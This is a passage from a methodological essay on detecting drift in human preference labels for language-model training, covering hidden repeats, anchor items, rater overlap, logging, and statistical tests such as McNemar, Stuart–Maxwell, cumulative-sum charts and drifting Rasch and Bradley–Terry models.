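Still, this is one of the few direct measurements on preference labels, and its participants agreed with themselves only about 69% of the time after three days. In the earlier example of a drifting pool, a large change in the raters' common standard lowered self-agreement to that level over six weeks. Self-agreement of 69% is therefore not evidence of drift unless the same raters do clearly better over a short delay.

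Knowing the categories well doesn't guarantee consistent labeling either. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert had devised the seven labels, but kappa between rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, compared with 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries. This is one person doing an unusually interpretive task, so the numbers themselves don't apply to chat outputs.

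### Anchor items and who labels them

Anchor items appear in every rater's batches and have fixed reference labels, so they can reveal drift that all the raters share.

Anchors are easier to write for facts than for preferences, where experts may disagree with a careful rater for good reasons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this with a rater who judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful judgments match the reference at a rate $a$, then

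$$\text{agreement with the reference} = 0.5 + \eta\,(a - 0.5)$$

The same formula works for repeats of early pairs that the rater first judged carefully, with $a$ as the rater's normal self-agreement. The table uses illustrative starting rates to show what happens when a rater who used to judge every pair carefully starts guessing on a fifth of them.

| Check | Careful on every pair | Guessing on one in five | Drop |
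|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, labeled by one expert | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| Hidden repeats | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Anchors with a nearly certain answer | 95% | 86% | 9 points |

Anchors whose correct answers are nearly certain detect guessing best. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from theory in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, and add that anchors should be formatted like normal items. In their experiments on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, anchors chosen this way revealed more about raters' behavior than the usual survey check of telling people which answer to click.

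However, easy anchors are bad at detecting changes in feature weights. In the bread example, raising the weight on warmth from 0.3 to 0.8 cut the chance of choosing the more accurate output from 60% to 35%. If that output led by four points on accuracy instead of one, the same change would lower the chance only from 97% to 92%. A manager who uses only easy anchors will catch raters who have stopped reading but miss those who have started giving more weight to a friendly tone.

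A good set of anchor items includes some trade-offs, in which one output is more accurate and the other is warmer or longer. These items don't need a known correct answer. If the pool chose the more accurate output 60% of the time in week 1 and 45% in week 8, something has changed, even if no expert can say which figure is right. Someone has to decide what the instructions call for before the change can be called an improvement or a mistake.

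One expert shouldn't decide an anchor's reference label alone. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a paper on OpenAI models trained to summarize Reddit posts, reports that researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons between outputs from one model, while agreement between researchers and raters was 77%. Where the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%. So it makes sense to have three experts label each anchor separately, discuss the disagreements, and save the result with their reasons and the version of the guidelines they used. If the guidelines change later, the experts should add a new reference label and keep the old one.

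Raters shouldn't get feedback on these anchors, because feedback can change the standard the anchors are meant to measure. Training items should come from a separate set.

*How Humans Help LLMs* analyzes how well bonuses for anchor results can work in theory. With $n$ checks per rater, a bonus proportional to the score falls short of the ideal contract by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$. With a pass/fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 15 checks to 150 would cut the shortfall tenfold under the proportional bonus and about fourfold under the pass/fail one. The theory assumes that raters adjust their effort to the pay, which Hata and colleagues' image workers barely did. A bonus should never depend on hidden repeats, because it would reward raters for recognizing old pairs and copying their earlier answers.

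### Overlap between raters

Overlap means giving the same pair to more than one rater. It shows which raters differ from their colleagues and whether the gap is growing. It can't detect drift that the whole pool shares.

Labeling every item three times is an expensive way to measure agreement between raters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three of its 16 experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.43. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts, so a rater whose batch is full of arts questions may disagree with others more often because of the subject.

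Stiennon's team sent most comparisons to a single rater but drew between 10% and 20% of each rater's work from a shared pool. A majority of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater, but the team still preferred to spend its money on more comparisons rather than on extra raters for each one.

The overlap also needs to connect all the raters. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six raters labeled TikTok content for hostility to immigrants. Three raters labeled each of 950 items, and a single rater labeled each of 3,800 more. The researchers rotated the triple-labeled items through all 20 possible trios, so each pair of raters had about 190 items in common. One rater applied the "anti-immigrant" label to 34–37% of items across the pilot and the main round, while the others applied it to 16–29%. Because this rater was stricter than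 the rest throughout, the gap was a difference between raters, not drift.

Discussing the overlapping items can change the standard raters apply. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes raters in Myanmar who labeled the same posts in pairs and held feedback sessions after each round. Their agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% in four rounds. They may have learned the definition or settled on a shared compromise, and the rise in agreement doesn't show which. Managers who hold such sessions should log the date of each one and keep anchors out of the discussion.

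### Random order and a frozen set

The software should assign pairs to raters at random, shuffle their order and randomize which output appears on the left. This takes almost no extra work. Without it, a rater who gets all the medical questions in month two may seem to have drifted because the questions changed.

Shuffling can't help with outputs that don't exist yet. When a new model arrives halfway through, the software should keep mixing old pairs into the new batches, so that raters judge both in the same week and in the same frame of mind.

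Random order also makes it possible to check for drift without collecting extra labels, by comparing early labels with late ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, instead split its labels into random halves and found a correlation of at least 0.966 between them. This shows that the sample was large enough, but each half contains early and late labels, so any drift affects both equally. Splitting the labels by date would test for change if the mix of items was the same in both periods.

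Before labeling starts, a developer can save a frozen set of a few hundred prompts from ordinary work, each with a pair of outputs from the early models, stored exactly as raters will see them. Unlike anchors, which are a small, chosen selection with reference labels, the frozen set represents the whole campaign and needs no reference labels. Different raters, picked at random, can judge each pair in the first week and the last, so memories of earlier answers don't affect the results. With 200 pairs, three raters per pair and three rounds, this takes 1,800 labels.

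Researchers who study search engines do something similar. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) follows a procedure from the 1990s in which two additional people judged a sample of documents again, to see whether different judgments would change the evaluation of the search systems. The method also works well for preference labeling, but facts in a frozen set of chat outputs go out of date, and after a few months the set may contain mistakes that no current model makes. Stable judgments on the frozen set are then weak evidence of how raters treat the newest outputs, so the developer should add a fresh sample with every new model while keeping the original.

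### Fresh raters held in reserve

If fresh raters judge the same pairs differently from raters who have spent weeks reading the model's outputs, long exposure to the work might be the cause.

New and returning raters might also differ simply because they are different people. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined for the third round of labeling and found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning raters found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. This gap doesn't show that the returning raters had lost half their sensitivity, because one newcomer can't represent the standard that the others had on their first day.

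Training a new rater to match the existing ones can hide drift. In the project described in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a new rater replaced one of the original three after they had labeled about half of the tweets needed for training data. The newcomer practiced on tweets the others had already labeled, discussed disagreements with one of the researchers, and began regular work after reaching the agreement level of the first three. This is a sensible way to replace a rater, but if the original raters had already drifted, the newcomer would have learned the drifted standard and agreed with them.

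The best arrangement is to recruit all the raters at once, train them on the same material, and randomly choose who starts later. This also avoids the problem seen in Chen and colleagues' votes, where people who arrive a year later bring a different standard from outside. It is expensive because people on a waiting list take other jobs unless the developer pays them to stay available.

A reserve of fresh raters also has limited statistical power in a small campaign. Suppose raters naturally differ by about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) in how often they choose the warmer output. With 15 experienced raters and five fresh ones, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 10 points, however many pairs they judge. Hidden repeats avoid this problem because they compare each rater's judgments with that rater's own earlier ones. A fresh reserve still has some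 use in a pool of 20, but I would fund it last.

### What to log

None of these checks works without a record of the conditions behind each label. For every label, the log should hold:

- a code for the rater, and the times when the pair appeared and the rater answered
- the pair's place in the session, and which output was on the left
- the model version behind each output
- the versions of the guidelines and the interface
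- whether the pair was a repeat, an anchor or ordinary work

The manager should also keep a dated list of feedback sessions, changes in pay and announcements to raters. Storing these records costs little, but the log poses a privacy risk because it tracks people's working habits minute by minute. The manager should therefore tell raters about the log and store the key that links codes to names separately.

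Recording versions matters because campaigns usually change as they run. Stiennon's team write that their quality procedures became more rigorous during the project. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a later OpenAI project, used three web interfaces that each went through several iterations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the labeling vendor made ad hoc improvements to its quality control during the project. Any of these changes could shift the labels, and an analyst who didn't know when they happened would probably attribute the shift to the raters.

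### Single ratings or comparisons

The developer also has to choose whether raters will score one output at a time or compare two. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested both formats on 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 preference data. They recruited 33 raters through a graduate computer science course, and two raters judged each item. The raters scored each output from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two outputs or declared no preference.

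Direct comparisons did not produce clearly better agreement than ratings. Two raters gave the same preference on 59% of items when they compared the outputs directly and on 54% when the researchers derived the preference from the ratings, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38 respectively.

When the same person judged the same item in both formats, the two preferences were identical 60% of the time, though most mismatches involved a "no preference" rather than a reversal. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things, but ordinary inconsistency could also explain much of the gap. Nobody in their study did the same task twice. In other research, people who compared ChatGPT answers twice in the same format matched themselves only 68% of the time.

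The reason to use comparisons in a long campaign is that they reduce the effect of drift, rather than that they improve agreement between raters. If a rater becomes harsher or more lenient, the change cancels out in a forced choice but remains in single ratings spread over ten weeks. Rating quality can also be hard to monitor. In a 2019 project, OpenAI tried a scale from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label, but found it hard to gauge how well raters were doing.

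Developers who need to know whether outputs are acceptable, not just which is better, can collect ratings of individual outputs for a small sample alongside the comparisons. They shouldn't switch formats halfway, because the switch could easily look like drift. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work in which preferences inferred from ratings disagreed significantly with those from rankings.

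### A plan for 20 raters

Suppose 20 raters each produce 300 labels a week for ten weeks, or 60,000 labels in total. The manager sets aside 5% for hidden repeats and 5% for anchors. Each week, each rater then gets 15 of each, which comes to 300 of each across all 20 raters.

The table gives approximate margins of error, in percentage points, assuming raters normally match their earlier labels 75% of the time and the anchors 90% of the time.

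| Check | Whole pool, 1 week | One rater, 1 week | One rater, 4 weeks | One rater, 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats | ±5 | ±22 | ±11 | ±7 |
| Anchors | ±3 | ±15 | ±8 | ±5 |

The manager can follow the pool from week to week, though the margin of error is wider when comparing two weeks, at about 7 points for repeats. A single rater's weekly figure is nearly worthless. Someone with a true self-agreement of 75% will quite often match only nine of 15 repeats, and a manager who raises this with the rater is reacting to chance. Detecting a change in one rater takes at least a month of data, and even then only large changes are detectable.

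In the first two weeks, all the repeats have to be pairs from a day or two earlier. These 600 short-delay repeats across the pool measure how inconsistent the raters normally are. From week 3, 12 of each rater's 15 repeats can come from the first two weeks and 3 from the previous day or two. The recent repeats show whether raters have become less consistent in general.

The campaign needs 150 anchor items, split into ten sets of 15. Each week, every set goes to two raters, and the sets rotate so that each rater sees each set exactly once. Every week's results cover the same 150 anchors and the same 20 raters, so neither easier items nor a different mix of raters can explain a change. By the end of the rotation, all 20 raters have labeled every anchor, which provides a good deal of overlap without extra labeling.

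At 20 comparisons an hour, the whole campaign takes 3,000 hours, including 300 for the checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its participants $14 an hour. At that rate, the campaign would cost $42,000, including $4,200 for the checks. *PADMÉ* (2026), which had engineers and researchers compare the work of AI agents, paid about the same per label, at $50 for 75 pairs. Specialists such as doctors or lawyers would cost far more. Three experts also need about 23 hours in total to label the anchors, plus time to discuss them.

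The plan leaves 54,000 labels for new pairs. Labeling every pair three times would cover only 18,000 pairs for the same money and still wouldn't detect a shift across the whole rater pool.

### What published projects disclose

Published accounts of preference data cover agreement between raters in much more detail than change over time. OpenAI's early papers are fairly detailed. In the 2019 project, the vendor sometimes checked its raters against a small number of labels from the researchers. Stiennon's team trained raters on comparisons with immediate feedback, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers, and later fired the weakest. The researchers occasionally did the task themselves to measure each rater's agreement with them. They reported agreement from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the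 easiest, but gave no breakdown by month.

In OpenAI's 2022 paper on self-critiquing models, about 5% of tasks went to ten raters each. The 2023 survey reports 72.6% agreement between raters who had passed a screening test for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, the company's researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time on average. These figures are useful as history, but none of them measures drift.

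Among later open datasets, Nvidia's HelpSteer2 (2024) has at least three ratings for each output, and its successor, HelpSteer3 (2025), includes individual raters' preferences and their written reasons. *Aya Model* (2024), from a project on multilingual models, collected only one rating for most examples and second ratings for a subset. PRISM (2024), a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models, records a participant ID and timestamp for each conversation. But each participant had at most six conversations, so the data can't show how a person's judgments change over weeks of labeling.

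A few projects report some data on change over time. Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) shows how the distribution of preference labels changed between batches. The TikTok project gives each rater's label rates for the pilot and the main round. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* use repeats to measure self-agreement directly, though the latter's three-day delay is too short to reveal much about a long campaign.

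Weak reporting is common well beyond preference data. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They rated the quality management as good or excellent in most of them and subpar in about 30%. But they could only credit the checks that a paper described. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their labeling methods private, so a company may use hidden repeats even if its technical report never mentions them.

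The 2026 projects still rely on human labels, often to train or test automatic judges. The research-report project used its 5,651 human comparisons to train a model that writes grading criteria. *PADMÉ* used a panel of six people to check synthetic data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model acting as judge predicted people's clear preferences 59.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a model trained on human labels. When a small set of human labels sets the standard for many more automatic ones, drift in the human labels spreads to the automatic ones.

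The public files from Stiennon's project are one good place for outsiders to start looking for drift. They give a rater code and a batch name for each comparison, so an analyst can follow the same person across batches. But the models and procedures also changed during the project, and an analyst can't fully separate those changes from changes in the raters using the files alone.

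## Estimating drift from the labels

Hidden repeats give the most direct estimate of drift, because the same rater judges the same pair twice. Suppose raters label 200 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter output, in the first week and again eight weeks later.

| First label | Later chose the longer | Later chose the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 85 | 15 |
| Shorter | 35 | 65 |

The raters gave the same label both times to 150 of the 200 pairs, so their self-agreement is 75%, which is normal. But of the 50 labels that changed, 35 moved toward the longer output and 15 moved away from it. If the raters had merely been inconsistent and their standard had stayed the same, about equal numbers should have moved each way.

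McNemar's test measures how far the changes are from an even split. With $b$ labels moving toward the longer output and $c$ moving away:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(35 - 15)^2}{50} = 8.0$$

The raters chose the longer output on 100 of the 200 pairs the first time and on 120 the second, a shift of 10 percentage points (95% interval from about 3 to 17). Steady raters would produce a shift this large only about once in 200 tries (p ≈ 0.005).

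Now suppose that 25 labels had moved each way. Self-agreement would still be 75%, but McNemar's statistic would be zero, with no sign of drift toward length. A manager who tracks only self-agreement can't tell these two campaigns apart, because self-agreement measures how inconsistent the labels are but not whether more of them moved in one direction, which is the evidence of drift.

The same distinction applies to ratings of single items. A rater who starts taking a point off every score has become harsher, but their new scores still correlate perfectly with their earlier ones. In *Reliability of Listener Judgments of Infant Vocal Imitation*, people rated the same pairs of sounds in five rounds, so the researchers tested each listener's general level separately from their consistency. One listener's ratings differed significantly between the first and third rounds, but not among the last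 three.

### Ways to get a false result from repeats

About 190 repeats give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point net shift if a quarter of the labels change. A 5-point shift takes about 780 repeats. In the plan for 20 raters, the pool judges 240 early pairs again each week from week 3, so one week gives enough repeats to detect the larger shift, and just over three weeks gives enough for the smaller one.

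The analyst should choose which features to test before looking at the changes. Testing ten unrelated features on steady raters gives a 40% chance of at least one "significant" shift at the usual 5% threshold. Dividing the threshold by ten brings that chance down to about 5%, but the shift toward length in the example would then be right at the threshold.

McNemar's test also treats the repeats as independent. Suppose 20 raters each contribute ten of the 200 repeats. The net movement of 20 labels could mean that every rater moved by one label, or that two raters switched all ten of theirs to the longer output while the other 18 showed no net change. The statistic could be the same in both cases, although only the first looks like drift across the pool. A safer method is to calculate each rater's net movement and test whether the average of those 20 numbers differs from zero. In the second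 case the difference isn't statistically significant, and the manager can see which two raters to look at.

The choice of which pairs to repeat can cause a less obvious error. A steady rater might choose the longer output 70% of the time and change a quarter of their labels on a second showing, half in each direction. The rater then switches away from the longer output on 12.5% of all pairs and toward it on another 12.5%. The switches away make up 18% of the pairs where the rater first chose the longer output, while the switches toward it make up 42% of the smaller group where the rater first chose the shorter one.

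If a manager repeats 100 pairs from each group to balance the sample, about 42 labels will switch to the longer response and 18 to the shorter one. McNemar's statistic is then 9.6 (p ≈ 0.002), even though the rater has not changed.

The manager can avoid this by drawing repeats at random from all the early pairs. If the balanced sample already exists, the analyst can weight the two groups by their original shares, which brings the net shift back to zero. Exam boards face the same problem when they rescore old answers. Donoghue and Sgammato compared the usual analysis of rescored answers with one that accounts for the rescoring design, and found that only the second was effective.

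### Scales with more than two answers

Some interfaces ask how much better the winning output is. Suppose raters give these answers on 200 repeated pairs:

| Answer | First showing | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Longer output much better | 50 | 35 |
| Longer output slightly better | 50 | 65 |
| Shorter output slightly better | 50 | 65 |
| Shorter output much better | 50 | 35 |

The raters have moved toward the middle of the scale from both ends, without coming to favor either length. If someone converts the answers to numbers and compares the averages, the two movements cancel out and the comparison shows no drift.

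The Stuart–Maxwell test compares how often raters used every category. Let $d$ be the list of changes in the category totals, leaving out one category because the changes must add up to zero. Let $V$ be the table of variances and covariances that those changes would have by chance. The statistic is

$$Q = d^{\top} V^{-1} d$$

With $K$ categories, the analyst compares $Q$ with a chi-square distribution with $K - 1$ degrees of freedom. With two categories, the test is the same as McNemar's test. Quantargo's *Stuart-Maxwell Marginal Homogeneity Test* documents a function that runs the test in R.

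The result depends on how individual answers changed as well as on the totals. Suppose that for each length, 22 answers softened from "much" to "slightly" and 7 went the other way, while 8 crossed the middle in each direction. Then $Q$ is 15.5 and p is about 0.001, so the shift toward "slightly" is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Sgammato and Donoghue (2018), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, compared $Q$ with the paired t test, which exam boards commonly use on averages. They ran two sets of simulations, one based on score tables from a real assessment. Both tests had good power when scores shifted in one direction. When shifts balanced out across the categories, the t test had little power, but $Q$ still worked well. $Q$ also detected almost all the drift that the t test did, so there is little reason to rely on the t test alone.

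The Stuart–Maxwell test ignores the order of the categories, so it treats "slightly better" and "much better" as unrelated answers. *Extending the Stuart-Maxwell Test to Account for Ordinal Category Levels* (2021) offers a version that uses the order. The Bhapkar test is more powerful than the Stuart–Maxwell test but tends to give too many false positives, according to *Testing Marginal Homogeneity in Matched-Pair Polytomous Data*. For a campaign with hundreds of repeats, the standard Stuart–Maxwell test is probably good enough.

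### Balanced repeats and a rate that jumped

Repeats can look balanced even when a rater's labels have changed. This happened in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of antithesis in research papers. Two of its authors read 1,000 uses of "rather than", in two batches of 500, and marked the ones that annoyed them.

Few of the 80 hidden repeats described earlier moved into or out of "annoying". Rater 1 moved three in and four out, and Rater 2 moved two in and none out. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Because the counts are so small, the appropriate test is an exact version of McNemar's, which calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely. It gives p = 1 for Rater 1 and p = 0.5 for Rater 2.

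Yet Rater 2's rate for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between the batches. Both results can hold because the repeats could show drift only within a batch, and Rater 2's rate was flat within each one. Each batch had its own 40 repeats, taken from early in that batch and shown again later in it.

Repeating items across the batches would have been the right design, but 80 repeats would probably have been too few. A 4.4-point rise would add only three or four labels to the "annoying" category, and reaching p < 0.05 takes at least six changed labels, even if they all change in the same direction. Detecting a shift of this size reliably would take about 320 repeats if 8% of labels move into or out of "annoying".

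The jump is uncertain. Rater 2 labeled roughly 14 of 250 uses annoying in the first batch and 40 of 400 in the second, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20. The researchers' test for a trend across the whole labeling order gives p = 0.07. In a later set, Rater 2's rate on 2026 papers fell back to 5.0%. This looks more like a standard that varies from session to session than a lasting drift, though the later set also included text the researchers generated with language models, which may have affected how Rater 2 judged the other items.

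Rater 1 felt that the phrase was getting more annoying as the work went on, but the labels only partly support this. In 2026 papers, Rater 1 marked 11.5% of uses as annoying in the first batch, 11.6% in the second, and 17.9% in the later set. In 2019 papers, it was none of 143 uses in the first batch and four of 100 in the second. A rater's own sense of drift is worth recording in addition to measuring drift from the labels.

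The researchers had also analyzed the first batch before they labeled the second, which could have primed them to notice more, so they recalculated their results within each batch. Their main comparison, between 2019 and 2026 papers, is less vulnerable to drift than either rate alone, because the software shuffled the items and any drift would have affected both kinds of paper. A preference campaign that compares two models gets the same protection if every batch mixes their outputs.

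### A running total for anchor items

Repeated items take weeks to accumulate, but a manager can track results on anchor items as they come in. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small shortfalls on these items until the total is large enough to indicate drift.

Suppose a rater normally matches the reference label on 85% of anchors and judges 60 anchors a week. The standard error of the weekly figure is

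$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{60}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. The rater's true agreement then falls to 78%. That is only 1.5 standard errors below normal, so an ordinary week won't stand out. A rule that reacts to shortfalls of two standard errors waits for a week below 76%, and a stricter rule of three waits for one below 71%.

The chart works as follows:

1. Subtract the week's agreement from 85% and divide by the standard error.
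2. Subtract an allowance of 0.5, so that trivial shortfalls don't add up.
3. Add the result to last week's total, and reset the total to zero if it is negative.
4. Investigate if the total passes 4.

As a formula, with $p_t$ for the agreement in week $t$:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{0.85 - p_t}{0.046} - 0.5\right)$$

If the rater scores exactly 78% every week, the chart passes the limit in week 4.

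| Week | Shortfall in standard errors | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 4.07 |

Real weekly figures fluctuate, so the signal may come in week 2 or week 8, and the average wait is closer to five weeks. When the chart does signal, the last week with a total of zero is a rough estimate of when the fall began. The manager can then check the log for a new model, a guideline change or a feedback session around then.

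The chart depends heavily on the expected rate. If the manager estimates it from two weeks of anchors, the estimate could easily be three points too high. A perfectly steady rater would then appear to fall short by 0.65 standard errors every week, slightly more than the allowance, and would trigger a false alarm after about 17 weeks on average.

This chart also detects only falling agreement. If the anchors include trade-offs between accuracy and warmth, two more charts can track the share of warmer choices, one to detect rises and one to detect falls. If a rater's errors go from evenly mixed to all in one direction, the first chart may miss the change, but one of the other two should detect it.

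### False alarms across many raters

On the usual approximation, a chart with these settings raises a false alarm for a steady rater about once in 330 weeks, so 100 raters with a chart each will produce about seven false alarms in half a year even if none of them drifts. Raising the limit from 4 to 5 prevents almost two-thirds of these false alarms but delays the detection of a real fall like the one above by about a week.

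In the 20-rater plan, each rater judges only 15 anchors a week, so it takes four weeks to collect the 60 that the example uses for one point on the chart. This makes individual charts of little use. But the pool judges 300 anchors a week, so the same seven-point fall is 3.4 standard errors, and a chart for the whole pool should signal in the second week.

A manager who still wants estimates for individual raters should expect the most extreme ones to be exaggerated. Among many raters with noisy measurements, whoever looks worst probably had bad luck as well as a real change. The usual correction pulls each estimate toward the pool's average:

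$$\text{adjusted shift} = \text{measured shift} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the rater's measured shift, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true shifts across raters. Suppose the average shift is zero and $\tau$ is 5 points. One rater judges 48 early repeats in four weeks, so $s$ is about 7 points. If those repeats show a 20-point shift toward longer outputs, the adjusted estimate is about 7 points. The manager should collect more repeats before confronting that rater.

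In *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018) built this correction into a model of 221 teachers who scored essays in Slovenia's national school-leaving exam over five years. They estimated that rater effects typically changed an essay's final score by 2 points out of 50, and changed one score in ten by at least 5. Most of this came from raters' inconsistency rather than from some being stricter than others. If preference raters are similar, the noise in a single rater's labels will usually be larger than the drift a manager is looking for.

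### Severity that changes from day to day

When raters score outputs one at a time, their severity stays in the data. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, uses a version of the many-facet Rasch model, introduced earlier, in which severity changes over time. For essay $j$, rater $r$ and day $t$, the odds of a score $k$ against the next score down are

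$$\ln \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = 1.7\,(\theta_j - \beta_{rt} - d_{rk})$$

The essay's quality is $\theta_j$, and the rater's severity on that day is $\beta_{rt}$. The last term, $d_{rk}$, allows for raters who use the scale differently, for example by avoiding the top score.

Older versions estimate each day's severity as if the other days had no bearing on it. Uto assumes that a rater starts each day close to where they were the day before:

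$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\, \sigma_r)$$

The parameter $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of the rater's daily change. A steady rater has a small $\sigma_r$, so the model treats a day of unusual labels mostly as noise.

Uto tested this on essays by 134 Japanese university students. Ten raters scored every essay on a five-point scale over four days, each in a different random order. Five more scored the same essays under instructions to behave in a particular way, and three of those five were told to drift. The table shows some of the estimates, on a scale where the essays' quality has a standard deviation of 1. Higher numbers mean a harsher rater.

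| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Typical daily change ($\sigma_r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| 6 | None | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 11 | Get harsher each day | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Get more lenient each day | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
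| 13 | Alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

The model recovered the direction of all three deliberate drifts. Rater 11's change was equivalent to making every essay 1.5 standard deviations worse. Most of the ten ordinary raters were steady, but Rater 4's daily changes were slightly larger than those of Rater 12, who was drifting on purpose. Because $\sigma_r$ doesn't distinguish a steady trend from ups and downs, an analyst also needs to look at the daily estimates.

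Linking the days improved the fit to the real scores, even when Uto left out the five instructed raters. But letting raters differ in how they used the scale improved one of the two measures of fit by 262 points, compared with 24 for linking the days. On the other measure, the simpler version was slightly better for the ten ordinary raters. Anyone running a campaign who has to choose between extensions should probably start with differences in scale use.

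The link helps most when there are few ratings. In Uto's simulations, where the true severities are known, it reduced the average error of the severity estimates from 0.24 to 0.17 when every rater scored every essay, and from 0.40 to 0.28 when only two raters scored each essay, which is closer to a labeling campaign. These results somewhat overstate the model's benefit, because Uto generated the simulated scores from the model itself.

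When data are thin, the results also depend more on how much drift the analyst assumes. Uto's estimates understated drift when the starting assumption allowed for very little of it, and made steady raters seem to fluctuate when it allowed for a lot. Analysts should therefore try several assumptions and distrust any drift that appears under only one.

### What links one week to another

No model can separate rater severity from output quality without some overlap between raters and outputs. Even with overlap, if every output were two points better and every rater two points harsher, the predicted scores would be the same. Zupanc and Štrumbelj dealt with this by requiring the raters' biases to add up to zero, which is reasonable for comparing raters with each other. But an analyst who applies this rule separately in each month assumes that the pool as a whole never drifts, so any shared change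 in severity will appear as a change in output quality.

Uto's data avoid this problem because each rater scored the essays in a different order, so one rater might score an essay on day 1 and another on day 4. If all the raters grew harsher together, the late scores would be lower than the early scores for the same essays.

In preference labeling, a manager can detect drift that raters share by having three raters judge the same pair in different weeks, such as weeks 1, 5 and 10. This isn't possible if all three judge it in the same week. The manager only has to assign the raters to those weeks at random and delay part of the overlap, at no extra cost. The rotating anchors in the 20-rater plan already work this way, since each set reaches different raters in different weeks.

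Shared raters alone are a weaker link than shared outputs. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, explains how exam boards put a new test on the same scale as an old one, usually by reusing some of the raters and tasks. The boards can fix the returning raters' severity at its earlier value and estimate the other parameters relative to it. An earlier guideline calls for at least five shared raters and five shared tasks, though Uto points out that it came with no justification. The method assumes that the returning raters haven't changed. If they have all grown harsher, the new students will seem less able than they are. A campaign that is trying to measure drift can't make that assumption, so it needs shared outputs.

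### Feature weights that change

Severity cancels in a forced choice, so drift in preference labels has to appear in the feature weights. The Bradley–Terry model can include them directly. The chance that rater $i$ chooses output A over output B in week $t$ becomes

$$P = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_{itk}\,\big[f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big]\right)$$

where each weight has four parts:

$$w_{itk} = \mu_k + a_{ik} + g_{tk} + h_{itk}$$

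The term $\mu_k$ is the average weight on feature $k$, and $a_{ik}$ is how much rater $i$ permanently differs from that average. The term $g_{tk}$ is the pool's shift by week $t$, and $h_{itk}$ is the rater's own shift on top of it. Both shifts start at zero in week 1. An analyst can link each week's shifts to the previous week's, as Uto does for severity.

Most campaigns can start with a simpler model. The antithesis study fitted a version without raters or weeks to existing preference data, to see whether raters favor responses that contain "rather than". After adjusting for length, the phrase was associated with 37% higher odds of winning in HelpSteer2 (a weight of 0.31) and 24% higher odds in HelpSteer3 (a weight of 0.22). The difference between the two datasets isn't itself evidence of drift, because their prompts and outputs also differ. Letting the weight differ between early and late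 labels would turn the model into a test for drift, and ordinary statistical software can fit it.

The table shows the smallest change in a weight that an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting between two periods. These values hold if the average label is about a 67–33 choice and the feature is unrelated to the others. The last column shows how the change would shift a 50–50 choice between two outputs that differ by one standard deviation on that feature.

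| Labels in each period | Smallest detectable change in weight | An even match becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (one rater, one week) | 0.49 | 62–38 |
| 1,200 (one rater, four weeks) | 0.24 | 56–44 |
| 6,000 (20 raters, one week) | 0.11 | 53–47 |
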